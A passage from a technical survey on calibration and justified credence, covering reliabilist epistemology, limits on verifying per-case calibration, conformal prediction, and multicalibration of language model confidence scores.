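His answer starts from accuracy, which improves as credence in a true proposition rises or credence in a false one falls. A credence is justified if its expected accuracy, calculated from the objective probability given the ground, is the highest possible or close to it. Under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, the credence with the highest expected accuracy equals the objective probability, so this account justifies the same credences as the other two. It also explains what is good about them.

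It also deals with the problem Dunn found in the Brier score. The cardinal process looked worse than the overcautious one because he compared scores based on different evidence. If we compare each credence with the best one available on the same evidence, 0.7 for cardinals cannot be improved, while 0.6 for blue jays scores 0.17 and the best credence would score 0.0475. The difference, 0.1225, is the squared gap in the table.

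The same reasoning gives a threshold for outright belief. If being wrong is three times as bad as being right is good, a belief is justified when its probability is above 75%. Ann's credence of 0.999999 that her lottery ticket lost is justified on all three theories. Her outright belief that it lost is also justified on Pettigrew's theory, unless being wrong is at least 999,999 times as bad as being right is good. He therefore disagrees with Martin Smith, who denies that the odds alone can justify that belief.

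### Hedging and the long run

In 1985 Seidenfeld criticised calibration as a standard for forecasters, over both short and long records. He argued that over short records, calibration rewards hedging. Suppose a doctor sees two patients with swollen fingers, one with little pain and one with severe pain, and honestly gives them a 50% and a 90% chance of a broken finger. The doctor could hedge by saying 70% for both.

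| Stated credences | Expected calibration score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.9 (honest) | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 (hedged) | 0.085 | 0.21 |

If the doctor states their honest credences, each patient is alone at their confidence level, so the calibration score compares each number with a single outcome of 0 or 1. If the doctor hedges by giving both patients the same number, the errors can partly cancel. The doctor can expect this to halve the calibration score, even though they don't believe the number for either patient. In Seidenfeld's terms, forecasters scored on calibration are tempted to act as if they had less evidence than they do, and to use the more predictable frequency of a larger class. The Brier score doesn't create this temptation.

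The reward for hedging shrinks as the record grows. With 50 patients of each kind, the expected calibration scores are 0.0034 for honesty and 0.0017 for hedging, so hedging gains almost nothing. Dunn's measure avoids the short-run problem because it uses stable frequencies instead of a short record, but it doesn't penalise hedging either.

A safer way to hedge is to give 0.5 to everything. If someone considers a claim whenever they consider its denial, exactly half of those propositions will be true, so they will be perfectly calibrated on a record of any length. Pettigrew points out that someone who gives 0.99 to a truth and 0.01 to its denial has a worse calibration score than this. Dunn accepts that the person who always says 0.5 is perfectly reliable. He compares them to someone who sees a tiger running towards them and believes only that either there is a tiger or there isn't. That person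 is reliable but has a different, serious problem.

Seidenfeld's criticism of long-run calibration draws on a theorem from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). Dawid proves that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be practically certain of being well calibrated in the long run. A forecaster is coherent if their credences obey the laws of probability and change with new evidence as those laws require.

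Suppose one forecaster thinks it rains on a random 30% of days and another thinks 60%. Each is certain that the long-run frequency will match their own forecasts, and at least one of them is wrong. Seidenfeld concludes that long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. Dawid thought the result destructive to the theory of coherence itself, because a coherent forecaster assigns zero probability to being badly calibrated, and real forecasters often are.

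This is a strong objection to calibration as advice, since neither forecaster could use calibration to correct their own opinion in advance. The objection is weaker against reliabilism, which makes justification depend on how often it actually rains, not on what the forecasters expect. If it rains on 60% of days for several years, anyone with the records can see which forecaster did better.

The choice of score can still change who counts as reliable, as Barry Lam found when he compared calibration with the Brier score in a 2011 paper on disagreement between people who are equally well placed to judge. Dunn gives a simple example with two burglar detectors. One responds to a certain sound with a credence of 0.6 that there is a burglar, and is right 60% of the time. The other responds to a certain shadow with a credence of 0.96, and is right 95% of the time. The sound detector is better calibrated,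 but the shadow detector has the better Brier score, at about 0.05 against 0.24 (lower is better).

Lam thought the Brier score had the advantage of treating an all-knowing person as an ideal. Tang replies that a credence can fall short of this ideal and still be perfectly justified, just as a gambler can make the most rational bet and lose. If someone sees only the silhouette of what may be a horse, a middling credence that it is a horse may be exactly right.

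### Average accuracy across similar situations

Coherence also permits absurd opinions. In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, Beddor imagines Ira, who starts out certain that the moon is made of green cheese and adjusts his other credences to fit. Ira obeys every law of probability, and as long as he does, no evidence logically consistent with a cheese moon will change his mind.

Beddor therefore requires that a person's starting credences be accurate on average across situations similar to their own. Suppose there are two such situations, one rainy and one sunny, and that accuracy is 1 minus the Brier score. A credence of 0.9 in rain has an accuracy of 0.99 in the rainy situation and 0.19 in the sunny one, for an average of 0.59. A credence of 0.2 averages 0.66, so it is more reliable than 0.9 even if it is actually raining. The most reliable credence is 0.5, which averages 0.75. In general,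 the most reliable credence equals the share of similar situations in which the proposition is true, which is Ramsey's rule again. Ira's certainty scores very badly because the moon is not made of cheese in any situation much like his.

Evidence complicates this. Suppose the person looks out of the window, and appearances are right 90% of the time. If it looks rainy, they should raise their credence from 0.5 to 0.9, but a credence of 0.9 is less accurate on average than 0.5 over the full set of situations. Beddor therefore judges the method of responding to evidence rather than the credence it produces on one occasion. Following appearances has an average accuracy of 0.91, compared with 0.75 for keeping a credence of 0.5 whatever one sees.

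He proves that the most reliable method is often the standard Bayesian one, which sets each new credence equal to the old credence conditional on the new evidence. The proof assumes that the starting credences are as reliable as possible, that the evidence is true, and that people can tell what evidence they have received. Under those conditions, a doctor who notices a patient's pain and ignores it uses a less reliable method than they could, so this version of reliabilism can explain a mistake that Dunn's measure misses.

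Beddor suggests that a credence is reliable enough if it is as reliable as the person can make it on that topic. By this standard, a credence of 0.7 that something is a cardinal can be fully justified. Tang had considered a similar standard and found it too lenient. Suppose someone knows that p implies q and that q is false, but cannot work out that p is false. Their low credence that p is false might be the best they can manage, but it hardly seems perfectly justified.

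Whether a single credence is justified still depends on which situations count as similar, and Beddor leaves open whether these are the ones closest to the actual situation or the ones with normal conditions. It also depends on how we count them. If we divide the rainy situation into a windy one and a calm one, two of the three situations are rainy, and the most reliable credence in rain rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. Beddor intends to count complete possible worlds, which can't be divided this way, but then someone has to specify how many similar worlds are rainy. He also offers a version that weights worlds by their similarity to the actual one, so the most reliable credence in rain is the total weight of the rainy worlds.

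## Can calibration on every question be guaranteed or checked?

The reliabilist theories of justified credence hold that the right confidence in a single case equals some frequency, which a forecaster has to estimate from a record of other cases. Asking each question once cannot distinguish a model with the same chance of being right on every question from one that is certain to get some right and the rest wrong, as the earlier example of the 50 hard questions showed. If a model gives 70% confidence to its answers to 1,000 different questions and gets 700 right, its confidence may have matched its chance of being right on every question, or it may have been 30 points too low on 700 questions and 70 points too high on the other 300.

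A longer test would not help. A coin weighted 70 to 30 could decide whether each of two models answers a question right or wrong. For the first model, someone tossed the coin for every possible question before the test and wrote the outcomes in a book. For the second, someone tosses it only when a question comes up. If no question comes up twice, no one can tell from a model's results whether the coin was tossed before the test or during it.

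The difficulty affects calibration per question when that means confidence must equal the probability of a right answer given the question's features. That probability is 0 or 1 on each question with the book, and 0.7 without it.

### No test can certify it

Zhao and colleagues use this argument to prove that no finite data set can verify that a forecaster is calibrated on each case. They consider a deterministic forecaster, which always gives the same forecast for the same case, and any yes-or-no test that examines the forecaster and some data. They assume that no case comes up twice. If the forecaster passes the test 95% of the time on data from one population, there is another population in which it is badly miscalibrated on every case and still passes at least 95% of the time.

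The proof in effect uses a randomly written book, with one outcome fixed for every possible case according to the true probabilities. Averaged over all possible books, the data look exactly like data from the original population, so the test passes the forecaster 95% of the time on average. At least one book must therefore have a pass rate of at least 95%. Every outcome is fixed under that book, so a forecaster that spreads its probability over several outcomes is wrong about every case.

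The theorem is about forecasts of quantities, but the same reasoning applies to answers that are either right or wrong. A constant confidence of 70% would pass any test of this kind equally often with or without a randomly written book, even though with the book it would be off by 42 percentage points on average.

Checking only large groups has a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar result for calibration on every group that makes up at least a given share of the cases, for any share below half, such as 40%. In the example, the 700 questions marked "right" in the book form such a group, with 100% accuracy and 70% confidence. No training method can guarantee calibration on each case either, because anyone could use the guarantee as a test.

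### A range instead of a number

A method can give a range for a probability, such as 60% to 80%, instead of a single number. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studies methods that learn from past cases with yes-or-no outcomes and then give such a range for a new case. She requires the range to contain the true probability at least 90% of the time, whatever the population is like, which statisticians call a distribution-free guarantee. This guarantee only has to hold on average over new cases, so it is much weaker than a guarantee for each one.

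Suppose the true probability is 50% for every case. Even with a million past cases, the method's ranges must average at least 90 percentage points in length, far wider than a range like 49% to 51%. This is because the method must also work for a second population, in which each case has its own probability, chosen evenly at random between 0% and 100%. The average is still 50%, and if no case repeats, the data look the same, so the method gives the same ranges. In the second population, the range must contain a random number at least 90% of the time, though the data give no information about that number. The chance that a range contains it equals the range's length, so the average length must be at least 90 percentage points.

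Barber derives the general bound. Let a be the share of cases in which the range may miss the true probability, and let t be the distance from the true probability to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. If every case has the same true probability, the average length is at least

1 − a/(2t) when a is less than t, and t/(2a) when a is between t and one half.

For a 90% guarantee, a is 0.1.

| True probability of every case | Smallest possible average length |
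|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.05 |

The formula does not include the number of past cases, so more data cannot shorten the range below these values. At 50%, one method that meets the bound gives the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and no range the tenth time. Barber also constructs a more general method whose average length approaches the bound as data accumulate, if the true probabilities can be estimated well.

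The bound is much smaller near 0 and 1 because cases can differ less when their average is extreme. If a model is right 99% of the time, its failure rate can be 10% or more on at most a tenth of the questions. A very good average therefore limits the failure rate on most single questions, although the model could still be certain to fail on one in a hundred.

### Conformal prediction and coverage

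A forecaster can give a range for the outcome instead of estimating a probability. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient to expect their blood pressure to fall by 10 to 15 mmHg. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed in the 1990s, produces such ranges from the predictions of any model.

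In the simplest version, a researcher fits a model to half of the patient records and uses it to predict the outcomes in the other half. Suppose the second half contains 99 patients. The researcher ranks the 99 errors by size and finds that the 95th smallest is 4 mmHg. The range for a new patient is the model's prediction plus or minus 4 mmHg. If the new patient comes from the same population, the error for that patient is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. The 95% chance holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model makes larger errors, so its ranges are wider.

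*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) describes the original method, which doesn't split the data. The method tries each possible outcome for the new patient and keeps those that would not make the patient stand out from the others. The guarantee requires only that the data be exchangeable, meaning that the order in which the patients arrive doesn't affect the probabilities.

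Statisticians call this guarantee marginal coverage, and it resembles calibration on average. It holds over all patients together, so coverage may be much lower for some groups. If 5% of patients are under 25, the ranges could miss all their outcomes and still reach 95% by covering everyone else's. Conditional coverage requires each patient's range to have a 95% chance of containing the outcome, given that patient's features.

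Barber and colleagues credit Vovk, as well as Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, with proving that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage in every population. If no patient's exact features ever recur, a method with this guarantee would need ranges of infinite average length for almost every patient. For any patient and any absurd outcome, such as a fall of a million mmHg, there is a possible population that matches the real one except that patients almost exactly like this one always have that outcome. If such patients are rare enough, the data will almost never include one, so the method cannot distinguish the two populations. Its range for this patient must then include the absurd outcome about 95% of the time, and the same reasoning applies to every other outcome.

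Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement, that the ranges contain 95% of the outcomes in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Giving everyone a 99.5% range meets this requirement. Those ranges miss only 0.5% of all outcomes, so even if every miss falls within a single tenth of the population, the ranges miss only 5% of that tenth. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do essentially better. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, 99.5% ranges are 43% wider than 95% ranges. Covering groups as small as 1% of the population this way would require 99.95% ranges, which are 78% wider than 95% ranges.

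The proof again depends on no patient appearing twice. If the ranges miss more than 0.5% of outcomes, we can take the patients whose outcomes they miss and add others until the group makes up a tenth of the population. More than 5% of the outcomes in this group are misses, so the method fails the requirement. In a population where a book fixes each patient's outcome, we can define this group by listing its patients' features, without mentioning outcomes, even if nobody could pick it out without knowing the outcomes.

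Conformal prediction is less useful when the only possible outcomes are right and wrong. The method can then return "right", "wrong" or both. Barber points out that unless the true probability is close to 0 or 1, the method will often have to return both, even if it is given the exact probability.

### What the theorems leave open

None of these results shows that a model's confidence is wrong on any particular question. A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated on every question, but no one could prove this from its record.

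The results also depend on two assumptions, the first of which is that no case repeats. But a language model can attempt each question twice, which would distinguish the two possibilities in the example of the 1,000 questions. A model with a 70% chance on each question would be right both times on about 49% of them, while one that follows the book would be right both times on 70%.

The second assumption is that nobody knows anything about how similar cases are related. The proofs allow populations in which almost identical patients have different outcomes. Barber notes that in her construction neighbouring cases can have very different probabilities even when the real probabilities change smoothly. Such sharp differences seem far-fetched for blood pressure but less so for factual questions, where a model could easily give the right capital for Austria and still name Sydney as the capital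 of Australia.

The theorems also do not rule out guarantees for a modest list of groups chosen in advance. They do not apply to calibration on each question if that means matching the available evidence. If nobody can tell the 700 questions from the other 300 beforehand, 70% confidence may fit the evidence on every question, even if the results are already settled in a book.

### Assuming that similar questions behave alike

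Exact guarantees are possible under strong assumptions. Tibshirani and colleagues show that the standard range from linear regression has exact conditional coverage if the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus bell-curve noise with the same spread for everyone. This holds even for a small data set, as long as it has more patients than features. But if the noise is larger for older patients, for example, their ranges will be too narrow to give the guaranteed coverage.

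A milder assumption is that the probability changes gradually as the features change. One can then estimate it for a new question from the results on the most similar old ones. With d features and n past cases, Barber gives the typical error of this approach as proportional to

n^(−1/(2+d)).

Halving the error therefore takes 2^(2+d) times as much data, which is 8 times as much with one feature, 4,096 times with ten, and about 5 × 10^30 times with a hundred. The increase is smaller if the probability is smoother still, or if the cases vary in only a few independent ways even with many recorded features.

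*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) develops a local version of conformal prediction under a smoothness assumption. The local method's coverage approaches the target for each case as the dataset grows, but each added feature slows this convergence. The paper keeps marginal coverage, meaning coverage on average across cases, as its main guarantee because it holds for any sample size and works with high-dimensional data.

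Barber cites a 1997 result by Mark Low that limits how far the data can reveal how smooth the probabilities are. If a range for one particular case must remain valid when the probabilities change abruptly, it cannot be as short as smoothness would allow when they change gradually. Getting the shorter range requires assuming smoothness in advance.

### Local calibration

Luo and colleagues use similarity to measure calibration near a single question. Their local calibration error compares confidence with accuracy among answers in the same confidence bin, giving more weight to questions that resemble the one of interest. A formula called a kernel turns the resemblance between two questions into a weight. In simplified form,

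local calibration error = |sum of weight × (confidence − outcome)| / sum of weights.

Suppose a model gives ten answers with 70% confidence each and seven are right, so the ordinary calibration error for the bin is zero. Three of the questions closely resemble the patient's question about a rare heart drug, and the model got only one of those right. If the three close questions have a weight of 1 each and the other seven have a weight of 0.1 each, the weighted accuracy is (1 + 6 × 0.1) / (3 + 7 × 0.1), or about 43%. The local calibration error is therefore 27 points.

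Luo and colleagues also propose a correction called local recalibration, which would replace the 70% with the weighted accuracy of 43%. They found that it gave more accurate confidence on images and on data in tables, and improved both fairness and the decisions based on the predictions.

The accuracy of the correction is limited by the evidence from the neighbourhood. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025), which extends the idea to predictions with many possible classes, bounds the estimation error using an effective number of neighbours. This is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, after the weights are scaled to add up to 1. In the example, the ten answers count as only about 4.5, so the estimate of 43% has a standard error of roughly 23 percentage points. A wider neighbourhood would reduce this noise but bring the estimate closer to the overall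 70%. If every question had the same weight, the measure would no longer be local, because it would compare confidence with accuracy in the whole bin.

The choice of kernel also brings back the reference class problem, because a kernel that gives more weight to heart drugs and one that gives more weight to rare drugs could produce different figures for the patient. So local calibration is a form of calibration per question only relative to a chosen measure of similarity. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) points out that testing a binning method on the same bins used to fit it is circular. The same concern applies if researchers use one kernel both to correct confidence and to measure the improvement.

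### Random forecasts

Zhao and colleagues instead make the forecaster random. Suppose a patient's blood pressure will fall by 12 mmHg. A forecaster that always gives this patient a median fall of 10 is always too low. One that gives a median of either 10 or 14 at random, with equal probability, is too low half the time, as a median should be. This is true for this one patient, without averaging over anyone else.

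Their method extends the idea from the median to the whole forecast. The forecaster draws a random number r between 0 and 1, and its forecast should give probability r to values up to the true outcome. If r is 0.3 and the true fall is 12 mmHg, for example, the forecast should give a 30% chance to a fall of 12 mmHg or less. One outcome per patient is enough to check this, because both r and the forecast are known. A forecaster that meets this condition is calibrated on each case.

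This property is weaker than it sounds. A deterministic forecaster can be calibrated on each case only by giving the true probabilities, but a random one can reach calibration partly through its own random draws. The patient sees only one draw, which may be the 10 or the 14, and has no way of knowing which. Averaging many draws into one forecast destroys the property. Zhao and colleagues describe a forecaster that ignores the patient and can get as close to perfect calibration as one likes by making its forecasts extremely wide and shifting them at random.

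The forecaster is therefore also trained to be sharp, which means concentrating its forecasts near the outcome. In experiments on crime rates in different communities, putting more weight on individual calibration reduced the error in the worst-calibrated fifth of the test data but made the forecasts less sharp. Ordinary recalibration after training improved calibration on average but did little for the worst groups. The method works best when the features almost determine the outcome and the forecaster's uncertainty comes mostly from ignorance. When outcomes are very noisy, calibration reduces sharpness much more.

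In a simulated loan market, a bank approves a loan only if its forecast gives at most a 25% chance that the customer is unqualified. If the forecasts are calibrated on each customer, no more than 25% of approvals go to unqualified people, regardless of who applies. Forecasters trained mainly for individual calibration earned the bank less than ordinary ones when customers applied at random, but more when customers applied only if they expected to profit from the bank's mistakes. Randomness in the forecasts protects the bank because customers can't rely on a particular mistake, but it does little for a patient who receives only one forecast. Zhao and colleagues also leave right-or-wrong outcomes to future work, so their method does not directly supply a confidence for a model's answer.

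### Limiting how many cases go badly wrong

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, look for a distribution-free guarantee between marginal and conditional coverage. Suppose a method predicts a range for each patient's outcome and should miss at most 10% of outcomes. Each patient has a miss rate, the probability that their range fails to contain their outcome. Marginal coverage limits the average of these rates to 10%, while conditional coverage limits each one to 10%. Lee and Ren propose limiting the average of the squared rates, or of a higher power, because this penalises large miss rates more heavily.

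The average squared miss rate is hard to estimate because the data contain only one outcome per patient. If a patient's miss rate is 10%, the squared rate is the chance of missing two independent outcomes for that patient, 0.1² or 1%, so estimating it directly would take a second outcome. Lee and Ren therefore use the outcome of a similar patient instead. Their method draws neighbourhoods of similar patients at random, assigns two patients to each, and gives a pair more weight when both fit the neighbourhood well.

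If the square root of the average squared miss rate is at most 10%, a randomly drawn neighbourhood has at most a (0.1/0.2)², or 25%, chance of a miss rate of 20% or more. Using cubes and a cube root instead lowers this limit to 12.5%. Limiting only the average miss rate to 10% would allow a chance of up to 50%. The guarantee holds for finite samples and needs no smoothness assumption. In Lee and Ren's experiments, the ranges were about as wide as those of ordinary conformal prediction when that method already performed well across different cases.

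However, up to a quarter of the neighbourhoods may still have a high miss rate, and the guarantee does not identify which ones. Each neighbourhood's miss rate is also an average, so a patient in it can have a much higher miss rate. Lee and Ren also describe a method by Rohan Hore and Rina Foygel Barber that shifts the new case slightly at random and guarantees coverage given the shifted case. This guarantee also averages over patients, because different patients could be shifted to the same point.

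*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers measures and open-source software for estimating how far a method falls short of conditional coverage. These measures can detect failures that follow a pattern, such as ranges that miss the true value for everyone under 25. But if each patient appears only once, a good result cannot guarantee coverage for every patient, because the misses might follow a pattern that the measures were not designed to detect.

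## How far can calibration be carried down through groups of questions?

The impossibility theorems still allow guarantees for a modest list of groups chosen in advance. For example, a hospital could require that a model's confidence match its accuracy on cardiology questions, on questions about rare drugs, and on questions from nurses, even though one question can fall into all three groups. *Multicalibration* (Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposed this requirement to protect against discriminatory predictions, and proved that a predictor can often meet it for a rich collection of overlapping groups.

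A model is multicalibrated over a collection of groups if, for every group g and every confidence level p that occurs in it,

P(correct | confidence = p and the question is in g) = p.

As the groups shrink, this comes closer to calibration on each question, meaning that confidence matches the probability of a right answer given the question's features. Multiaccuracy is weaker and requires only that the average confidence in each group equal the group's accuracy, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they can in Höltgen's test.

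### Correcting one group at a time

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard way to reach multicalibration. The method starts from any confidence rule and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

1. Round every confidence to a fixed grid, such as multiples of 10%.
2. For each group and each confidence level in it, compare the confidence with the observed accuracy.
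3. Find the combination of group and level with the largest error, which is the squared gap multiplied by the share of all questions it covers.
4. Replace the confidence on those questions with their observed accuracy, and round again.
5. Repeat until every group's error is within a chosen tolerance.

The procedure has to repeat because groups overlap, so a correction for cardiology can worsen calibration on questions about rare drugs. It always ends because each correction lowers the Brier score (apart from the effect of rounding), and that score cannot fall below zero. If 5% of the questions have a confidence of 80% but an accuracy of 60%, correcting them lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.2², or 0.002. A confidence rule can get a perfect ECE by hedging, but these corrections also make its confidence estimates more accurate.

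The definition that Detommaso and colleagues use allows larger errors in smaller groups. The average squared gap within a group may be as large as α divided by the group's share of all questions. If α is 0.01, a group with half of the questions can have a typical gap of about 14 percentage points, and a group with 5% of them can have one of about 45 points. For a group with 1% of the questions, the limit on the average squared gap is 1, which permits any error.

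### Errors that cancel inside a group

In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) give an example in which the choice of groups hides an error. There are three equally common items. Items 1 and 3 form one group, and item 2 forms the other. The tolerance α is 0.2.

| Item | True probability | Starting confidence | Corrected on the two groups | Corrected with item 1 as a third group |
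|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The confidence in item 2 is 0.9 too high, which exceeds the tolerance, so the procedure corrects it to 0. Items 1 and 3 share a confidence of 0.2, which is 0.8 too low for item 1 and 0.2 too high for item 3. These errors partly cancel, so the group's confidence is only 0.3 too low on average. That is within the tolerance, so the procedure stops. If item 1 also forms a group of its own, item 3 no longer offsets its error. The procedure then raises item 1's confidence to 1, and the Brier score falls from 0.227 to 0.013.

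A stricter tolerance would not have exposed the error. With a tolerance of zero and only the two original groups, the procedure would give items 1 and 3 a confidence of 0.5 each, which matches the group's average exactly but is 50 points off for both items.

Adding groups can also make the result worse. In another of their examples, three items have true probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.6, and starting confidences of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group contains items 1 and 2, the procedure corrects both and leaves item 3 unchanged, for a Brier score of 0.13. Adding a group of all three items also requires ordinary calibration. The largest error is then on items 1 and 3 together, which share a confidence of 0.2 but have an average probability of 0.8. The procedure raises both to 0.8, the same confidence as item 2. Because no group separates items 1 and 2, it can no longer correct them separately,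 and it stops with a Brier score of 0.32. Without any tolerance, it would continue to confidences of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, for a score of 0.25, still worse than the original 0.13.

Fedorova and colleagues prove that extra groups can improve the final Brier score only if they offer a larger correction than the original groups at some step, or reveal errors that remain at the end. The second example shows that this condition is not sufficient, so experiments are needed to determine whether a particular set of groups helps.

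### The cost of smaller groups

The amount of data needed to calibrate a model within groups depends more on how small the groups are than on how many there are. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, the data that multicalibration needs grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles that factor. But it also grows as the rarest group becomes rarer. Estimating an accuracy of about 70% with a standard error of 5 points takes 84 marked answers. If a group makes up 1% of the questions, we would need about 8,400 answers to get 84 from that group, and if it makes up 0.01%, about 840,000. To check several confidence levels within the group, we would need 84 answers from the group at each level.

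In the extreme case, every question is its own group. If each question appears once in the data, the procedure would copy the answer key for those questions and leave the model's confidence on every new question unchanged. This is calibration on single questions, so the same impossibility results apply.

Limited computing power can also make it infeasible to calibrate predictions within a group. Dwork and colleagues consider outcomes that are fixed in advance, half 1 and half 0, but which no efficient program can guess better than chance. Predicting 50% for every case is then the best anyone can feasibly do.

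They use this idea to define a standard for predictions called outcome indistinguishability. We can simulate results from a model's confidences, for example by marking an answer "right" with 70% probability if the model's confidence in it is 70%. An auditor then receives a question paired with either its real result or a simulated one, and accepts or rejects the pair. The model meets the standard for a chosen set of auditors if each of them accepts real and simulated results at nearly the same rate.

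In the earlier example of 100 questions, suppose an auditor accepts a result whenever the question is easy and the answer is right. The auditor accepts 50% of the real results. If the model gives every answer 70% confidence, the auditor accepts only 35% of the simulated results, so the model fails. If the model gives 100% confidence on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, the auditor accepts 50% of both the real and the simulated results.

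The strength of the standard depends on what the auditors can see. Dwork and colleagues describe a medical board that checks a program's predictions of five-year survival. If the board sees only patients' files and outcomes, the standard is equivalent to multiaccuracy. If it also sees the prediction for each of those patients, the standard is equivalent to multicalibration. A board could also ask the program about patients of its own choosing, or read the program's code. A program can satisfy even these boards, but under plausible assumptions it may have to be far more complex than the tests they run.

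The equivalence with multicalibration defines more precisely which groups count as recognisable in Hu's argument, because each set of auditors corresponds to a specific collection of groups.

### Choosing groups for language models

Fairness research usually groups people by recorded features such as age and sex. Questions to a language model have no such labels, so someone has to create them. Detommaso and colleagues, who introduced multicalibration to this field, tried two ways. One sorts questions into clusters with similar meanings. The other has a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it requires at least high-school knowledge or is ambiguous.

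They tested four models from that period, including Mistral-7B, and found that the standard multicalibration procedure overfits, meaning it fits chance patterns in the data it learns from. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to medicine, the uncorrected confidences had an average Brier score of 0.305. Ordinary calibration without groups lowered it to 0.230, but standard multicalibration lowered it only to 0.252.

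Their improved version corrects larger sets of answers at once, such as every answer in a group with a confidence of 70% or less. It adjusts those confidences with a fitted curve and stops when the Brier score on a separate set of answers no longer improves. It reached a Brier score of 0.225, slightly better than ordinary calibration.

The results within topics looked more impressive, but for medicine at least, most of the improvement seems to have come from fitting a curve and not from using groups. On medical questions, the average squared calibration error was 0.055 after ordinary binning, or a typical gap of about 23 points, and 0.006 after the improved procedure, or about 8 points. Fitting one curve to all the answers, without any groups, gave an error of 0.007.

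*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why users might care about calibration within groups even when the overall figures look acceptable. Two people use a model that gives every answer 80% confidence. One asks two questions about countries and gets two wrong answers, while the other asks two about politics and gets two right answers. The calibration error is 0.8 for the first person and 0.2 for the second, and the average of 0.5 describes neither person's experience. Pooling the four answers first, as ECE does, lowers the error to 0.3, because half the answers are right.

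Four answers are too few to establish anything about calibration, so Manggala and colleagues also give an example with known probabilities. A model gives 80% confidence on four equally common questions, and its true chances of answering them correctly are 60%, 70%, 90% and 100%. The model is perfectly calibrated on average. If the first two questions form one group and the last two another, its confidence is 15 points too high on the first group and 15 points too low on the second. Correcting the confidence for each group would give 65% and 95%, which are still 5 points off on each question.

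Their method represents each question and its answer as a list of 768 numbers, so that pairs with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then repeatedly divides the pairs into smaller groups according to these numbers and recalibrates each group separately. The groups don't overlap, so this is group calibration and doesn't need repeated corrections. The researchers suggest at least about 50 marked answers for each confidence level. Ten rounds of division can produce 1,024 groups, which would require more than 51,000 marked answers even if each group used only one confidence level. To work with less data, a second version first fits a curve that shares information between groups.

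Across five question-answering benchmarks, the methods improved calibration within groups by around 10 to 40%, and improved performance by up to 30% when the system could decline to answer. As with local calibration, however, the results depend on how similarity is measured.

### Groups based on the model's reasoning

Fedorova and colleagues noticed that grouping answers by topic can hide errors that appear when they are grouped by features of the model's reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers had a language model read this text and answer yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, revises an earlier claim, or independently checks a step. Each property defines a group of answers whose reasoning has that property.

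Confidence can be calibrated for a topic as a whole and still be far off for some groups of questions within it. In one study, researchers corrected confidence by topic and then looked at computer security answers given with 70 to 80% confidence.

| Answers about computer security | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Reasoning considers several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
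| The rest | 76.4% | 90.6% |

The model looks well calibrated on the topic as a whole, but it is about 26 points overconfident when it has weighed several answers and about 14 points underconfident otherwise. The last row covers 53 answers, which implies about 34 in the row above it. The 50.0% in that smaller row therefore has a standard error of nearly 9 points, but the difference between the two rows is too large for sampling error alone to explain. Fedorova and colleagues present this case as an illustration, so it may be more extreme than most.

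They tested the method more broadly with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, which answered each question once. Two of the four benchmarks, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, are multiple choice, while TriviaQA and PopQA ask for short factual answers. The table gives Brier scores on answers held out from the correction procedure.

| Groups used for correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
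| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One group with all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Ordinary calibration accounts for most of the improvement on every benchmark. Adding reasoning to topics lowers the Brier score by a further 4.5 to 15.0%, with the smallest gain on PopQA. On the other three benchmarks, reasoning alone does almost as well as the two together.

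Correcting by reasoning alone also improved calibration within topics, although the procedure never used the topics. Among MMLU answers with an initial confidence of 90 to 100%, ordinary calibration left the model overconfident when its reasoning expressed uncertainty and underconfident when it didn't, in all six topics the paper shows. When topics share a pattern like this, data from one can help correct another, which partly makes up for the shortage of data in small groups.

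The method needs features of the written reasoning that keep predicting errors, and marked answers to questions like those people will ask. The reasoning doesn't have to show how the model reached its answer. Corrections based on reasoning carried over fairly well from one benchmark to another, but each predictor did best on the benchmark it was fitted to.

Unlike grouping by topic, grouping by reasoning can give two answers to the same question different confidences, for example if the model weighs several options on one attempt and none on the next. A confidence of 50% is then the accuracy of answers with this kind of reasoning, not the model's success rate on the question. The 34 uncertain answers may also differ in other ways. If we split them evenly by whether the model checked its work, each half would have only 17 answers, and an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of about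 12 points.

### When two good models disagree

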